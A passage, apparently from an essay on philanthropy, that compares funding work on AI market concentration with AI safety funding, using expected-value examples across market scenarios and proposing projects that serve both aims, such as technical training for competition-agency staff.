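| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers and the largest technology firms |

Compute and chip providers win in all four scenarios. Work on cloud switching or Nvidia's sales methods is therefore a safer investment than work on the power of model developers, which would matter most under Big AI. Suppose each scenario has a 25% chance. A project that brings $10 million in benefits under Big AI and nothing otherwise is worth $2.5 million on average, while a cloud project that brings $4 million in every scenario is worth $4 million.

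Uncertainty can also make waiting worthwhile. If the Big AI project costs $2 million, starting now brings an expected gain of $0.5 million. A donor who waited to see which market developed would pay only if Big AI arrived. If the late project brought $6 million in benefits, waiting would be worth 0.25 × ($6 million − $2 million), or $1 million. If it brought only $3 million, waiting would be worth $0.25 million. The donor should act now if waiting would cut the benefits by more than 60%, as it might when the project concerns a merger that companies can't easily undo.

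Gahntz recommends policies that would help in most of the scenarios: making services work together, reducing the cost of leaving a cloud provider, buying from alternative suppliers, and attaching conditions to public AI spending. He writes mainly about Europe. He advises the Economic Democracy Fund, which pays for work on corporate power, though he says the views are his own.

Safety funding also depends on which scenario occurs. Gahntz thinks only Big AI justifies the very high valuations of the frontier laboratories. Much of the money safety groups expect would come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, so it depends on the same valuations. If models become cheap and interchangeable, model developers will have less market power, but safety may also lose many of its future donors. A funder who plans to leave safety to those shareholders is therefore relying on the Big AI scenario.

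### Work that serves both aims

A project that reduces both risks can be the best use of a dollar even if it is less effective at each than a specialised project. In the example with $600 million and $30 million, if safety matters ten times as much as market power, the next dollar does twice as much good when spent on market power as on safety, or two units of good compared with one. A joint project that is 70% as effective as a specialised one at both tasks produces 0.7 × (2 + 1), or 2.1 units, slightly more than the market-power project. At 60%, it produces 1.8 units, and the donor should choose the market-power project.

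Spending on technical staff for competition agencies could pass this test. An engineer who can check whether Nvidia slows down rival chips on Hugging Face could also tell an agency whether a company's safety reason for excluding a competitor is genuine. Donors usually can't pay an agency's staff, but they can fund training for people who might take such jobs and independent technical studies that officials can use. Research on how hospitals or banks could switch AI providers quickly could also pass.

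The main risk is that projects described as serving both fields will serve neither well. A general conference on AI and power might attract both kinds of donor without changing a contract or preventing an accident. Funders can guard against this by asking for one concrete result in each field before they pay, such as a tested method for moving a hospital's AI service to another supplier and evidence that the replacement passes the same safety tests.
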